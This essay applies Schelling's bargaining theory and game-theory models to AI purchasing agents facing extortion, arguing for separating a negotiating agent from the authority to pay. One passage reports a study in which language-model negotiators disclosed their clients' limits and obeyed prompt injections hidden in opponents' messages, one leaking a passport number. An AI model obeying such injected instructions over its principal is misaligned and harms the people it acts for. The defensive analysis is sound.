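# AI negotiators that cannot pay or concede to threats

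## Threats, and the split between talking and paying

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks on someone's behalf. It reads and answers messages, places orders and, if its owner allows it, spends money. The ability to spend money gives people a reason to threaten it. One proposed defence is to split the system into a component that talks to outsiders but cannot pay, promise or give anything up, and a separate component that holds the money. Anyone considering a threat would then know that the component receiving the demand cannot meet it, and might not bother.

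Most of the reasoning behind AI negotiators that cannot concede goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote about house sales, wage disputes and nuclear deterrence. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), he argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". A negotiator who visibly cannot give way may therefore do better than one who can.

### What counts as a threat

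Suppose a firm's AI purchasing agent receives three emails. A steel supplier says it is raising its price by 8% and won't negotiate. A packaging supplier says it will stop deliveries until the firm pays an overdue invoice. A stranger says he has copied the firm's files and will publish them unless the agent sends him $50,000. All three senders are pressing the agent to pay, but only the stranger is making a threat in the sense used here.

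In *Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), Schelling says that someone who makes a threat declares he will do "what he would manifestly prefer not to do if the contingency occurred", and does so only to change the other party's choice. Schelling prefers the word "warning" when the speaker would have good reason to act anyway. A householder who tells a trespasser that she will shoot is making a threat, but if she says she will call the police she is giving a warning, since she would want to call them. The packaging supplier is also giving a warning, since a business has good reason to stop delivering to a customer who does not pay.

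The steel supplier's message fails a different test, which concerns the target. Philosophers usually separate threats from offers by comparing the proposal with a baseline, which is how things would have gone for the target without it. The entry on coercion in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a robber with a holiday salesman. Refusing the robber leaves you worse off than you would normally be, while refusing the salesman only means you have no holiday. *Coercion* (2026), a teaching handout on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, treats a merchant who raises prices as making a poorer offer. That seems right for the steel supplier, even though a price rise leaves customers worse off than they were last week.

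The right baseline can be hard to determine. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a slave owner who regularly beats a slave and one day proposes to skip the beating in return for some service. The proposal is an offer if the baseline is what the slave can expect to happen, but a threat if the baseline is how he ought to be treated. Extortion over stolen files is a threat on either baseline, because the firm neither expects nor deserves to have strangers publish its records.

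Defences of this kind can do less against a stranger who has a buyer for what he threatens to publish. In August 2026 the state of Berlin refused an extortion demand over data stolen from its network. *Berlin says it won't pay ransom after hackers steal government data* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the Rhysida ransomware group claimed the theft and advertised the files for auction from 30 bitcoin, about $2.3 million. A thief with a buyer has a reason to sell regardless of what the victim does, so his demand is closer to what Schelling calls a warning than to a threat. The victim cannot remove the buyer by changing its own payment arrangements. The example therefore assumes that the stranger has no buyer and that publishing would bring him some trouble, some risk of arrest and no money.

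### Commitment and credibility

Once the firm has refused, the threat has failed, so it is unclear why he would still publish. Myerson (2009) argues in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* that if a threat is valuable only because it influences someone's choice, there is no general reason to expect the threatener to want to carry it out after that choice. A threat is credible to the extent that its target believes the threatener would carry it out. Promises and refusals need credibility in the same way.

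Schelling's remedy is commitment, which means removing or penalising some of one's own later options so that others change their behaviour. In his example, a buyer would like to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. Saying that $16,000 is his limit achieves little, because the seller knows he would rather pay $19,000 than lose the house. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. His limit is now real, and he only needs to show the seller the bet. The bet works because the penalty is larger than the most he could gain by breaking his word, which is just under $4,000. With a penalty of only $1,000, he would still rather pay $18,000 than lose the house.

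Extortionists make their threats credible mainly through reputation. A gang that attacks many firms has a reason to publish the files of one that refuses to pay, because the next victim will hear of it. The gang also needs a credible promise to keep the files private after payment, since otherwise victims gain nothing by paying. Victims have reason to doubt this promise. ITPro's *Companies are still paying ransoms to cyber criminals despite official advice* describes a survey by the security firm Proofpoint in which 58% of UK organisations hit by ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) agreed to pay, and 22% of those that paid then received a second demand.

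The firm would also like to commit itself to refusing, and the easiest way is to announce that it never pays. Suppose that publication would cost the firm $200,000 in lost contracts and legal fees. Once the stranger holds the files, paying him $50,000 looks like a saving of $150,000, provided he keeps his word. The announcement would bind the firm only if the penalty for breaking it exceeded that saving. Embarrassment is rarely that large a penalty, and the stranger can work this out as well as the firm can.

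Governments have faced the same difficulty with hostages. In *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, Lapan and Sandler (1988) used a simple game-theory model to examine when a government would want to commit in advance to not negotiating with terrorists. Sandler and Arce (2003) explain in *Terrorism and game theory* that the policy's effectiveness depends on its credibility, and that the pledge is "time inconsistent": a government that sincerely makes it may regret it once the captors hold someone important enough. They add that a fanatical group, like the thief with a buyer, may go ahead even when it believes the pledge, if a failed negotiation still brings publicity or martyrdom.

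Companies break such pledges in large numbers. The data-security company Cohesity surveyed organisations in 2024, and SecurityInfoWatch's *Cohesity research finds organizations overestimate their cyber resilience* reports that 77% of respondents said their company had a "do not pay" policy and 69% said it had paid a ransom in the past year. If both figures describe the same respondents, at least 46% had the policy and paid anyway. In an earlier Cohesity survey, 84% had a policy and nine in ten had paid over two years, so by the same reasoning the overlap was at least 74%. Cohesity sells protection against these attacks, and its respondents are not a random sample of the world's firms. Even with a generous discount for that, knowing that a target has a policy against paying gives a threatener very little information about whether it will pay.

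### The purchasing agent, whole and divided

Demands like the stranger's are now common. *Extortion-Only Attacks Increase, With Data Theft Dominating Ransomware* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a rise in attacks that rely on stolen data alone. Backups let a victim restore locked files, but they don't stop criminals from publishing stolen ones. Some victims pay. *US government body paid $1M in data-theft extortion* (Popa, 2026) describes a leaked chat and a bitcoin trail showing that an American public body gave the extortion group Kairos $1 million to suppress stolen files.

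If the firm had built the purchasing agent as a single program, the same software would read the mail and hold the company's payment details. It could meet the stranger's demand within a minute, at any hour, without asking anyone. The firm may have instructed the agent never to pay extortion, but the stranger cannot see that instruction, and even if he could, he might still try disguising his demand as an urgent invoice.

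Now the firm divides the system between a negotiator and a controller, both acting for the firm, which is the principal. The negotiator handles the inbox. It can ask for quotations, haggle over delivery dates and recommend a deal, but it cannot send money or commit the firm to sending any. The controller can do both, and might be a finance officer or a second program that pays only for goods the firm has ordered and received. Software permissions that the negotiator cannot change keep the two roles separate. When the demand for $50,000 arrives, the negotiator can truthfully reply that it has no way to pay.

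The stranger might ask for a password or a customer list instead of money, and a negotiator that could supply either would still be worth threatening. He might also ask for a signature on a $50,000 consulting contract. If the negotiator could bind the firm to it, the controller would later have to honour it, and the split between talking and paying would have achieved nothing. Schelling noted in *An Essay on Bargaining* that being unable to make an enforceable promise can protect a person from extortion, just as being unable to perform the act demanded can.

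Using a negotiator like this is a form of delegation, in which an agent plays in the principal's place under instructions or incentives that the principal sets beforehand. Schelling saw two ways that delegation strengthens a bargaining position. The principal can give the agent instructions that are hard to change and visible to the other side, as when a board authorises a buyer to spend $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. Or the principal can choose an agent with different incentives. An insurance company, for example, will take a small claim to court where the policyholder would not, because it has a reputation to protect in later cases. The split between talking and paying relies on the first way, fixed limits, so threatening the negotiator is useless even if it shares all of the firm's aims.

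People have protected employees in this way for a long time. Schelling mentions lorries with signs saying that the driver has no control over the alarm and lock, time locks on bank vaults, and a Yale rule that instructors could not change a grade once they had recorded it. His best example is the secret ballot. A voter who could prove how he voted could sell his vote or be threatened into voting a certain way. Because secrecy is compulsory, he can't prove how he voted, so there is no point in threatening him.

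### Refusal, spending caps and inability

Schelling wrote, "The protection against extortion depends on refusal, unavailability, or inability, to negotiate." A firm that has one of these may easily mistake it for another.

A firm with a policy of refusing to pay can still send $50,000, even if it says that it won't. Some firms and governments do hold to their refusal. Berlin's governing mayor, Kai Wegner, said publicly that the state would not comply with an extortion demand, and it did not. The Rhysida gang then published the data, which reportedly included sensitive emergency plans and information about state employees (Coker, 2026, *Rhysida Publishes Berlin Government Data After €2m Extortion Demand*). Berlin's refusal may deter the next gang, but it could not protect files that had already been stolen. A firm that separated talking from paying only after a theft would have the same problem.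 Schelling advises showing obstinacy before the other side has committed itself to the threat.

A spending cap limits how much an extortionist can get from each demand but still leaves extortion profitable. Suppose the undivided agent may spend up to $10,000 without approval. The demand for $50,000 now fails, so the stranger asks for $9,500, and perhaps for another $9,500 next month. A cap helps Schelling's house buyer because a seller who must choose between $16,000 and nothing takes the $16,000. An extortionist who must choose between $10,000 and nothing will take the money too. Lowering the cap to zero comes closer to the split, but an agent with no budget may still be able to give away something else, such as a password.

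A negotiator that can't be reached can't receive a threat, just as Schelling's racketeer cannot sell protection to a customer he cannot find at home. This is hardly an option for a purchasing agent, which has to be reachable by sellers it doesn't know. Separating talking from paying is an attempt to keep the agent reachable while making it useless to an extortionist.

### Seeing the split and going round it

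The attempt's success depends first on whether the threatener can see the split. Schelling called a binding limit a needless surrender of flexibility unless the other side can plainly see and understand it. If the stranger wrongly believes that the purchasing agent can pay, he makes his threat, gets nothing, and may publish the files anyway to keep up his reputation. The firm then suffers the harm as well as the drawbacks of the split. The negotiator's word is poor evidence, because an undivided agent with full access to the bank account could send the same reply, and hard bargainers have always said they lack the authority to agree, whether or not it was true.

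The threatener may also be able to get around the split between talking and paying. Schelling raised this problem with his own house example. The seller can find the third party who holds the buyer's bet and offer him a small sum to cancel it, pointing out that otherwise the house will sell for $16,000 and the third party will collect nothing. Schelling concluded that commitments by contract mostly "shift the locus and personnel of the negotiation", in the hope that the new person will be harder to reach or less inclined to give in. The split likewise shifts the negotiation to whoever can pay. The secret ballot is stronger because it leaves nobody who can prove how the voter voted. In the purchasing example, the firm still has $50,000 and still fears publication, and the stranger can write to the finance officer directly or ask the negotiator to pass on his message.

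## Why a negotiator without authority can deter a threat

Schelling's house buyer doesn't need his $5,000 bet if he can send an agent whose $16,000 limit only an absent board could raise. Even if the seller persuades the agent that the house is worth $19,000, the agent can't pay that much, so the seller must take $16,000 or lose the sale. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling compares this with the doctrine of the "last clear chance" in accident law. When two drivers are heading for a collision and only one can still prevent it, that driver has the last clear chance. A bargainer who visibly gives up his own freedom to act leaves that chance to his opponent.

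An extortionist tries to leave his victim with the last chance to prevent the harm. He steals a firm's files, sets a deadline and says he will publish them unless the firm pays. If his message goes to a negotiator that cannot pay, the negotiator cannot use that chance. The extortionist must then either publish for no money or back down, and he would have done better not to make the threat. An extortionist who foresees this will leave the firm alone.

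In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) describes a threat as a commitment about one's second move. The target moves first, by complying or refusing, and the threatener has already committed to a response. If the target cannot comply, the threat has no choice to influence. Schelling mentions a robber who holds up a rich man with no money on him. The robber gets nothing unless he takes a hostage and waits for payment. Stolen files serve as such a hostage, since the thief can keep them until he finds someone with access to the firm's bank account. A negotiator who cannot pay therefore protects the firm only to the extent that the thief has trouble reaching someone who can.

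### Fixed limits and different incentives

Fixed limits, like those on the lorry driver and the Yale instructor, work even for people who are neither brave nor stubborn. But the limit has to last as long as the negotiation. If the buyer's board could meet the next morning, the seller would send the agent back for more money, and $16,000 would be only an opening offer. Economists call such a change in an agent's instructions or authority "renegotiation".

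Firms may already be setting such limits on AI agents for other reasons. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a paper on supply-chain bargaining, suggests that a cap on the number of rounds, or a software check that blocks unprofitable deals, could work as a commitment towards the other side. It offers this as an idea for researchers to test.

Instead of having a fixed limit, an agent may be free to give way but have his own reasons not to, like the insurance company that goes to court over a small claim. Schelling illustrates this with a small game, presented here as a deal between a supplier and a buyer. The supplier offers its normal terms or makes a harsh demand, and the buyer then stands firm or gives way. Against a harsh demand, the buyer gets 1 by giving way and 0 by standing firm, so he gives way. The supplier gets 5 from this and would get only 3 from normal terms, so it makes the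 harsh demand. The buyer could instead irrevocably hand his decision to an agent who earns one unit more by standing firm, whatever the supplier does. A harsh demand would then bring the supplier only 2, so it would offer normal terms, which are worth 5 to the buyer. After paying the agent 2, the buyer would keep 3, more than the 1 he gets by acting for himself.

The weakness of this arrangement is that somebody can bribe the agent to give way. Once the supplier has made a harsh demand, the agent loses 1 by giving way, while the supplier ends up 2 better off than under normal terms. If the supplier pays the agent a bribe of 1.5, both gain at the buyer's expense. No bribe would enable the lorry driver to open his lock. An AI agent that has access to the money and has merely been told to be stubborn is more like the buyer's agent than the lorry driver, because a stranger may find some wording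 that gets it to pay.

Sending an agent does not guarantee a better deal, because the other side can send one too. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) showed that when both players act through agents and everyone knows the agents' contracts, suitable contracts can make any efficient outcome (one where nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse) the only equilibrium of the game. Segendorff (1996), in *Delegation and Threat in Bargaining*, compared agents with and without the authority to decide what their own side does if the talks fail. The principals did better with agents who lacked that authority, but at least one principal was still worse off than if the two had bargained in person.

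A related idea in political science is the "Schelling conjecture", which holds that a diplomat gains from having a hawkish legislature that must approve any deal. Such a legislature blocks bad agreements but may also block good ones, and Humphreys notes in *Strategic Ratification* that earlier models gave mixed results for this reason. In his own model, where the legislature can reject one deal in the hope of a better one, the conjecture holds very widely as long as failing to agree is harmful. The exceptions involve very impatient negotiators and prizes that are hard to divide. *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints* covers talks where both diplomats need approval at home. The diplomat with the tighter constraint gets the better deal if both know the facts, but the opposite can happen when information is incomplete.

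All of this work concerns deals that both sides want, where the main danger of giving a negotiator rigid instructions is that the deal falls through. A firm facing extortion doesn't want a deal and would prefer that talks never start, so this objection is much weaker. It becomes strong again if the extortionist goes ahead with the extortion anyway, because failed talks then lead to publication.

A firm may do better with fewer options because others may not believe it would refuse if it kept them all. Users of the discussion forum LessWrong discussed a similar case after one of them, gwillen, described ordering pizza. He could haggle over the last slice at a family-run shop, but the staff at a chain had no power to change the price, so he paid what the menu said. One commenter objected that an ideal reasoner would gain nothing from lacking authority, because it could just refuse to haggle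 and others should treat its refusal exactly as they would treat a clerk's lack of authority. Another replied that the outcome depends on what the customer believes. Customers find it easy to believe that a cashier will not exceed his authority, but hard to believe that an owner will turn down a profitable sale, even if he swears he will.

The reply seems right for firms as they are. So many companies break their own policies against paying that few threateners will believe a firm that says it won't pay. A firm whose refusals everyone trusted could deter extortion without separating the negotiator from the authority to pay.

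### When a threat is worth making

A simple model shows how much the split has to achieve. The numbers are invented, and can be read as thousands of dollars. The threatener demands D = 100. Carrying out the threat would cost him K = 20 in trouble and risk of arrest. Making the threat costs him m = 5, most of which goes on breaking in to steal the files. He carries out every threat that fails, in order to protect his reputation. If p is the chance that somebody pays, his expected gain is

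p × D − (1 − p) × K − m.

This is positive only if p is greater than (K + m)/(D + K), which is 25/120, or about 0.21, so the threatener needs roughly one victim in five to pay. Schelling used a similar test for threats that might fail, which required the chance of success to be high enough to outweigh the loss from failure. His test left out the cost of making the threat. Without that cost, the required chance here would be one in six.

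Threatening an undivided agent that pays with probability 0.6 is worthwhile, with an expected gain of 60 − 8 − 5 = 47. That probability is close to the payment rate in Proofpoint's UK survey. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) gives a lower baseline of about 30%, at which the threatener still expects to gain 11. The experts consulted for that paper thought the rate depended mainly on the victim's finances, backups, insurance advice and policies, and hardly at all on how well the extortionist communicates.

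With the split, the threatener is paid only if his demand reaches the controller, which has probability r, and the controller then gives in, which has probability c. The chance of payment is therefore r × c. If r = 0.3 and c = 0.5, that chance is 0.15, and the threatener expects to lose 7. If he is better at reaching the controller, so that r = 0.6, the chance doubles to 0.3 and he expects to gain 11. This is less than the 47 he expected to gain before the split, but he still expects to profit, so he is not deterred.

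With c at 0.5, the firm needs to keep r below about 0.42. If every demand reaches the controller, c has to be below 0.21, so the controller must refuse about four out of five demands. A firm gains nothing by separating its negotiator from the authority to pay if the negotiator forwards every threat to a finance officer who gives in easily.

| Case | Chance of payment | Threatener's expected gain |
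|---|---|---|
| Undivided agent | 0.60 | +47 |
| Split, r = 0.3, c = 0.5 | 0.15 | −7 |
| Split, r = 0.6, c = 0.5 | 0.30 | +11 |
| Split, r = 0.3, c = 0.5, half-sized threat (K = 10) | 0.15 | +1.5 |
| Split, r = 0.3, c = 0.5, threatener only bluffs (K = 0) | 0.15 | +10 |

The last two rows show how a threatener might adapt. Schelling pointed out that someone who worries that a threat will fail has reason to make a smaller one, or to threaten only a chance of carrying it out. Our threatener could say he will toss a coin and publish the files if it comes up heads. This halves his expected cost of carrying out a failed threat and makes the demand slightly profitable again, provided the controller is almost as frightened of the coin toss as of certain publication (c must stay above about 0.45). A firm that would lose 400 from publication would still expect to lose 200 from the coin toss, so it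 might still be willing to pay 100.

Bluffing is a bigger problem for the defence. A threatener with no reputation to protect can send his demand, wait, and ignore the firms that don't pay. He loses only the 5 he spent on each failed threat, so he breaks even if one firm in twenty pays. The split discourages threateners because failed threats are expensive, so it does little against people who lose little when a threat fails. It still limits what they collect, since the bluffer would have expected to gain 55 from the undivided agent.

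So far the threatener has known for certain that the firm uses a split. Suppose instead that he believes this with probability v, and otherwise expects to meet an undivided agent. When r is 0.3, his expected gain is −7 × v + 47 × (1 − v), which is negative only if v is above 47/54, or about 0.87. He must be nearly sure of the split to be deterred, because he gains far more if it is false than he loses if it is real. Li (2026), in *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, reaches a stronger result for contracts, where commitment power that the other party cannot see earns its owner nothing. When r is 0.6, no value of v deters the threatener, because he expects to profit even when he is certain about the split.

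The figure of 0.87 also applies to a threatener who writes to thousands of firms without investigating any of them. In this case, v is the share of firms that have a working split. Until that share reaches about 87%, the campaign is profitable overall, and firms with a split receive the same threats as everyone else.

### Why the threatener has to know in time

In the example with r = 0.3, the threatener expects to lose 7 if he starts and nothing if he stays away. Once he has broken in, he has already spent the 5, leaving aside the trivial cost of sending an email. He then expects to lose only 2 more by going on, so learning about the split at this point would barely deter him.

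Suppose he learns of the split only after he has announced the threat, and that by backing down he would lose 30 in credibility with later victims. He presses his demand, because he expects to lose only 2 by doing so. If nobody pays, he publishes, because he loses 20 that way, which is still less than 30. The split therefore leaves the firm worse protected. It makes payment less likely without preventing the threat, so the chance that he publishes rises from 40% to 85%.

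Schelling describes how some police forces gave their officers traffic tickets that were numbered and impossible to erase. An officer who wrote down the licence number before speaking to the driver could no longer be talked or frightened out of issuing the ticket, and the driver could see that. This worked only if the officer wrote first, because speaking first gave the driver a few seconds in which a threat could succeed. Myerson observes that game theorists often used to treat conflicts as though everyone chose a complete plan at once, which tends to hide questions about timing and information.

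A firm using the split would therefore want potential thieves to know about it before they break in, since a notice in the negotiator's reply to a ransom demand would come too late to deter the break-in. The firm could describe the arrangement on its website or in the agent's ordinary correspondence, although neither would prove that it was real.

Threateners can commit themselves early too. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that some commitments may be credible only if no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to hand them over to AI agents. The same ability that helps an agent keep a promise also helps it carry out a threat. An extortionist might set up a program that he cannot stop and that will publish stolen files unless he is paid by Friday. If he does this before he learns that the firm's negotiator cannot pay, neither side can back down.

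Schelling described the same trap with two people bargaining by post. Each can sign a letter that binds him completely, but neither can know what the other has signed until the letter arrives. If both sign, their positions may be incompatible, and then there is no sale. In the extortion case, the thief publishes the files and gets nothing, and both sides would have preferred almost any other result. The risk may discourage a careful extortionist from committing himself before he has looked at his target, but it does not deter a careless one.

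### What the negotiator must be unable to give

In the model, D is whatever the threatener wants, so the split has to cover much more than bank transfers. A negotiator that cannot send money may still be able to pay in another form, by approving a refund, issuing a credit note, changing a supplier's bank details or accepting an inflated invoice for later payment.

A negotiator that cannot pay should also be unable to make binding promises. Schelling remarks that one of a corporation's legal privileges is the right to be sued. This is a privilege because nobody would lend to a company or sign a contract with it if they could not take it to court. The power to make a binding promise is useful in ordinary business, but it is dangerous under threat. For a negotiator to be safe from demands for promises, outsiders need to understand that nothing it says creates an obligation until the controller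 confirms it.

Ordinary terms of trade are harder to deal with, because a purchasing agent that can agree to a later delivery date or a slightly higher price can concede something. During a normal negotiation, a dishonest supplier could threaten to make the files public unless the agent accepts its price. Schelling discusses this problem in tariff talks. If two governments are bargaining over cheese and cars, one may threaten to raise some other tariff purely as a punishment. The threat would not be effective if the instructions given to the other side's representatives did not allow them to consider anything else. A firm could likewise have its negotiator discuss only the goods on order and reject any message that links them to something else.

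It could also keep the possible concessions small. If the most the negotiator can give away is worth 15 to the threatener, and it gives way with a chance of 0.6, he gains 9 on average from concessions but loses 13 on the threat and its failures, so the threat isn't worth making. If the negotiator always gave way, any concession worth more than 5 would make the threat worthwhile. Small concessions are therefore safe only if the negotiator sometimes refuses them, or if they are worth less than the effort of making the threat. Removing the power to make any concession would be safer still, but a purchasing agent that cannot agree even provisionally on a delivery date would be of little use.

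Information may be the easiest thing to extract from an AI negotiator. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) had 17 openly available language models negotiate for simulated people over matters such as refunds, medical bills and second-hand sales. Liu told each model the worst deal its client would accept and instructed it not to go beyond that limit. Sixteen of the 17 revealed the limit to the other side more often than they broke it, and models revealed it in between 2% and 80% of their negotiations. A simple rule-based agent captured 70% of the available gain on average, but captured nothing when Liu added a sentence stating its client's limit.

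Some of the models also obeyed instructions hidden in the other side's messages (prompt injection), in between 5% and 57% of the negotiations where Liu tried it. One model gave out its client's home address and passport number in reply to a message disguised as an automated compliance check. These models are smaller than the leading commercial ones, which may do better, and Liu's scripted opponents exploited every disclosed limit more ruthlessly than today's AI negotiators tend to. But Liu also tested a possible remedy on one model, and the result is worrying for anyone building a split. A software guard that blocked unauthorised binding actions stopped nearly all unauthorised agreements, but it did nothing to stop disclosures because it did not inspect what the model wrote.

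An extortionist could use such disclosures to undo the split. If the negotiator tells him which finance officer approves payments and how to phone her, r rises. If it tells him that the firm's insurance covers ransoms up to $100,000, c probably rises as well. Doubling r from 0.3 to 0.6 turned his expected loss of 7 into a gain of 11. Disclosing passwords is worse, since someone with the right one may not need to ask for payment. The negotiator must also be unable to change its own permissions, or a threatener could demand that it do so first.

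Here too, withholding information from a negotiator is safer than instructing it to keep the information secret, because it cannot reveal what it has never known. A purchasing agent needs to know roughly what the firm will pay for steel, but it doesn't need to know who approves the payments or what the firm's insurance covers.

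## What the split is worth when the threatener cannot verify it

In the model above, with r at 0.3, the threatener stayed away only if he was about 87% sure that the firm had a split. The model took that belief, v, as given, but in practice he has to estimate it. He cannot inspect the firm's software, so he has to reason about what a firm in that position would have done. The firm may have kept the negotiator's power to pay and falsely said it had removed it. A firm can therefore build a sound split and still have no credible commitment, because outsiders have only its word.

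Economists have studied the same problem with agents whose contracts outsiders cannot read. To apply their results here, suppose for now that the controller never pays extortion. The negotiator pays if it secretly has the power to, and otherwise nobody pays. As before, the demand is 100, making the threat costs 5, carrying it out costs 20, and publication costs the firm 400.

### The power to pay, kept in secret

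Suppose the firm announces that its negotiator cannot pay. The threatener can't see whether this is true, so he will treat an honest firm and a lying one the same way. If he makes the threat, a firm that can pay loses 100 instead of 400. If he stays away, the power to pay does no harm. The firm therefore never loses by secretly keeping that power. The threatener can work this out too, so he has reason to ignore the announcement.

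Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, reached this conclusion for agents in general. He asked whether a contract can commit an agent when outsiders cannot observe it, and found that a game has the same Nash equilibrium outcomes with and without such agents. (In a Nash equilibrium, neither side could do better by changing only its own plan.) The result requires two conditions, which Katz thought would usually fail. Everyone must know that some contract would get the agent to do exactly what the principal wants, and the principal and agent must have the same preferences over income and effort. Li also found that a player gains nothing from hidden commitment power.

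Extortion has two Nash equilibria even when the firm has no agent. In one, the threatener makes his demand and the firm pays. In the other, the firm plans to refuse and the threatener, expecting this, stays away. Neither side can gain by changing its plan alone, since the firm loses nothing by planning to refuse if no threat comes. Game theorists usually discard the second equilibrium because the firm would abandon its plan once threatened. Katz's result doesn't rule out that hiring an agent could restore it, even if the threatener can't verify the split.

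### Koçkesen and Ok's bargaining game

*Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) explored that possibility with a small game in which a proposer makes a low or high offer and a responder accepts or rejects it. The table compares the payoffs with those of the extortion example, where making a threat corresponds to a low offer and staying away corresponds to a high one.

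| First move and reply | Proposer, responder | Threatener, firm |
|---|---|---|
| Low offer accepted / threat made and paid | 5, 1 | 95, −100 |
| Low offer rejected / threat made and not paid | 0, 0 | −25, −400 |
| High offer accepted / no threat | 1, 5 | 0, 0 |

If the two play in person, the responder accepts a low offer, because 1 is better than nothing, so the proposer makes one. The proposer already gets the most he can and has no use for an agent. The responder might gain from one. He can hire her on a "tough" contract, which pays her only if she rejects a low offer or accepts a high one, or on a "weak" contract, which pays her only if she accepts, whatever the offer is. Suppose her fee and the cost of hiring her come to 0.5 altogether. (Once they reach 4, hiring her cannot pay.)

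When the proposer can read the contract, the outcome is a simple example of Schelling's argument: the responder chooses the tough contract, the proposer makes a high offer, and the responder keeps 4.5.

Now suppose the proposer knows he is facing an agent but can't see what her contract contains. A low offer gets him 5 from a weak agent and nothing from a tough one, while a high offer gets him 1 from either. He therefore does better with a low offer if he thinks the chance that she is weak is above 1/5. This leads to two kinds of equilibrium.

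In the first kind, the responder hires nobody and gets 1. He would like to hire a tough agent, but the proposer would then believe the agent had at least a 1/5 chance of being weak and would make a low offer, which a tough agent would reject. If the proposer's belief is exactly 1/5, both offers are equally good for him and he may choose between them at random. But he must make the low offer with probability at least 7/8, because otherwise the responder would gain by hiring even a weak agent.

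In the second kind, the responder does hire an agent and chooses the tough contract with probability at least 4/5. The proposer makes a high offer, the agent accepts it, and the responder keeps 4.5, just as if the contract had been public. The responder loses nothing from the agent's toughness because the proposer never makes a low offer.

Koçkesen and Ok then proved that the example is typical of games in which the players take turns and can see each other's moves. If hiring an agent costs little enough, a principal who uses a hidden contract can get any Nash equilibrium payoff that beats what he would get by playing in person, as long as the other side's moves make sense at every stage. But when both sides move at once, Katz's pessimistic conclusion holds whenever the game has only one equilibrium.

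Extortion is a sequential game in which the firm moves second, like the responder. The threatener gains 95 if the negotiator can pay and loses 25 if it can't, so he stays away when he thinks the chance of a real split is at least 95/120, or about 0.79. This threshold is below the earlier 0.87 mainly because the controller in this version never gives in. An unverifiable split can therefore deter threats if threateners expect such splits to be real, but it can fail completely if they don't, and the payoffs don't determine which expectation a firm will face.

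### Does hiring an agent signal toughness?

Koçkesen and Ok thought that only the equilibrium with the tough agent was reasonable. They argued from forward induction, in which a player infers from someone's earlier choice what that person must be planning to do next.

A proposer who expected to bargain with the responder in person but finds an agent instead can infer that the agent is tough. A responder who expected a low offer would not pay 0.5 for an agent who was going to accept it, since he could have accepted it himself for free. He must have expected a high offer, which makes sense only if agents are usually tough. The proposer could instead treat the hiring as a mistake and assume that the agent is weak, but people rarely hire by accident, because hiring takes time and money. The proposer therefore makes a high offer, and the responder, foreseeing this, hires a tough agent. Koçkesen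 and Ok turned this reasoning into a formal test for equilibria. They showed that if hiring is cheap and an agent could improve the principal's position, no equilibrium without an agent passes the test.

A weakness of this argument is that once proposers treat every agent as tough, a responder who secretly hires a weak one gets the same high offer, and he does better than with a tough agent if a proposer makes a low offer anyway. Similarly, a firm never does worse by secretly keeping the power to pay. Koçkesen and Ok acknowledge that their preferred equilibrium does not survive if the players successively rule out choices that are never better than an alternative and sometimes worse.

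A simpler objection for AI agents is that firms have other reasons to use them. Suppose the agent saves the responder work worth 2 instead of costing him 0.5. A weak agent who accepts a low offer then leaves him with 3, against 1 if he bargains in person. He would hire her even if he had no interest in commitment, so the proposer can't infer anything about her contract from her presence. Koçkesen and Ok excluded this case by assuming that the responder has nothing else to do with his time.

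Firms usually deploy AI agents to save money or labor rather than to resist threats. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a survey of practitioners who had agents in use, 80% gave higher productivity as a reason, 72% gave fewer hours of human work, and only 12% mentioned reducing risk. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* points out that automation in purchasing lets a firm bargain with suppliers who are too small to be worth a human negotiator's time. A stranger who finds a program answering the firm's mail will correctly assume that it is there to save money.

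These figures don't show how many firms have separated talking from paying, and a firm that bought its agent for productivity may also have done so. If the 12% had all built a split for protection and no other firm had, a threatener who knew only that he was dealing with an AI agent would put the chance of a split at 0.12, far below the 0.79 that would keep him away. People may even draw the opposite inference from the one Koçkesen and Ok expected. In the ultimatum experiment in *Strategic Delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001), responders whose delegation was unobserved ended up with less because proposers thought the delegates were more willing to accept tough offers.

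### When the firm would want the split anyway

Contract terms written for ordinary business reasons can also help the defence. Katz found that when his two conditions fail, terms that a principal writes only to motivate the agent or share risk with her may commit her as a side effect. An outsider who cannot read the contract can still believe it contains such terms, because he can see why the principal would want them.

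In gwillen's pizza chain example, the customer has never read the staff handbook, but he assumes that a cashier can't haggle because a chain that let every cashier set prices would soon have trouble with its accounts. He doesn't need to suppose that the chain was thinking about hagglers.

A firm has similar reasons to keep payment details away from a program that reads strangers' emails. If the negotiator can pay, hidden instructions like those that worked on some of Liu's models could make it send money without anyone making a threat. But being able to pay the stranger who copied the firm's files would save the firm $150,000 if he kept his word. If the firm expects such a demand once in fifty years, that ability is worth $3,000 a year on average. The firm would choose the split, even if no outsider could ever find out, if the fraudulent and mistaken payments it prevents, minus its running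 costs, come to more than $3,000 a year. A threatener who knows roughly how such firms operate can work this out without inspecting anything.

Fear of fraud is probably the best reason to believe in a split that one cannot see, and that reason gets stronger as the practice spreads. But it explains only why a firm would stop its negotiator from paying, not why its controller would refuse to pay for stolen files. Someone in the firm has to be able to pay suppliers, and that person can usually pay an extortionist too. The assumption that the controller never gives in therefore needs other support.

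### Partial visibility and repeated dealings

*Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997) described situations in which a principal who could have played in person benefits from using an agent, even though nobody can observe the terms on which the agent acts. It found that the benefit depends on the kind of delegation, whether the game may be repeated, and the probability that the other side observes the terms after all.

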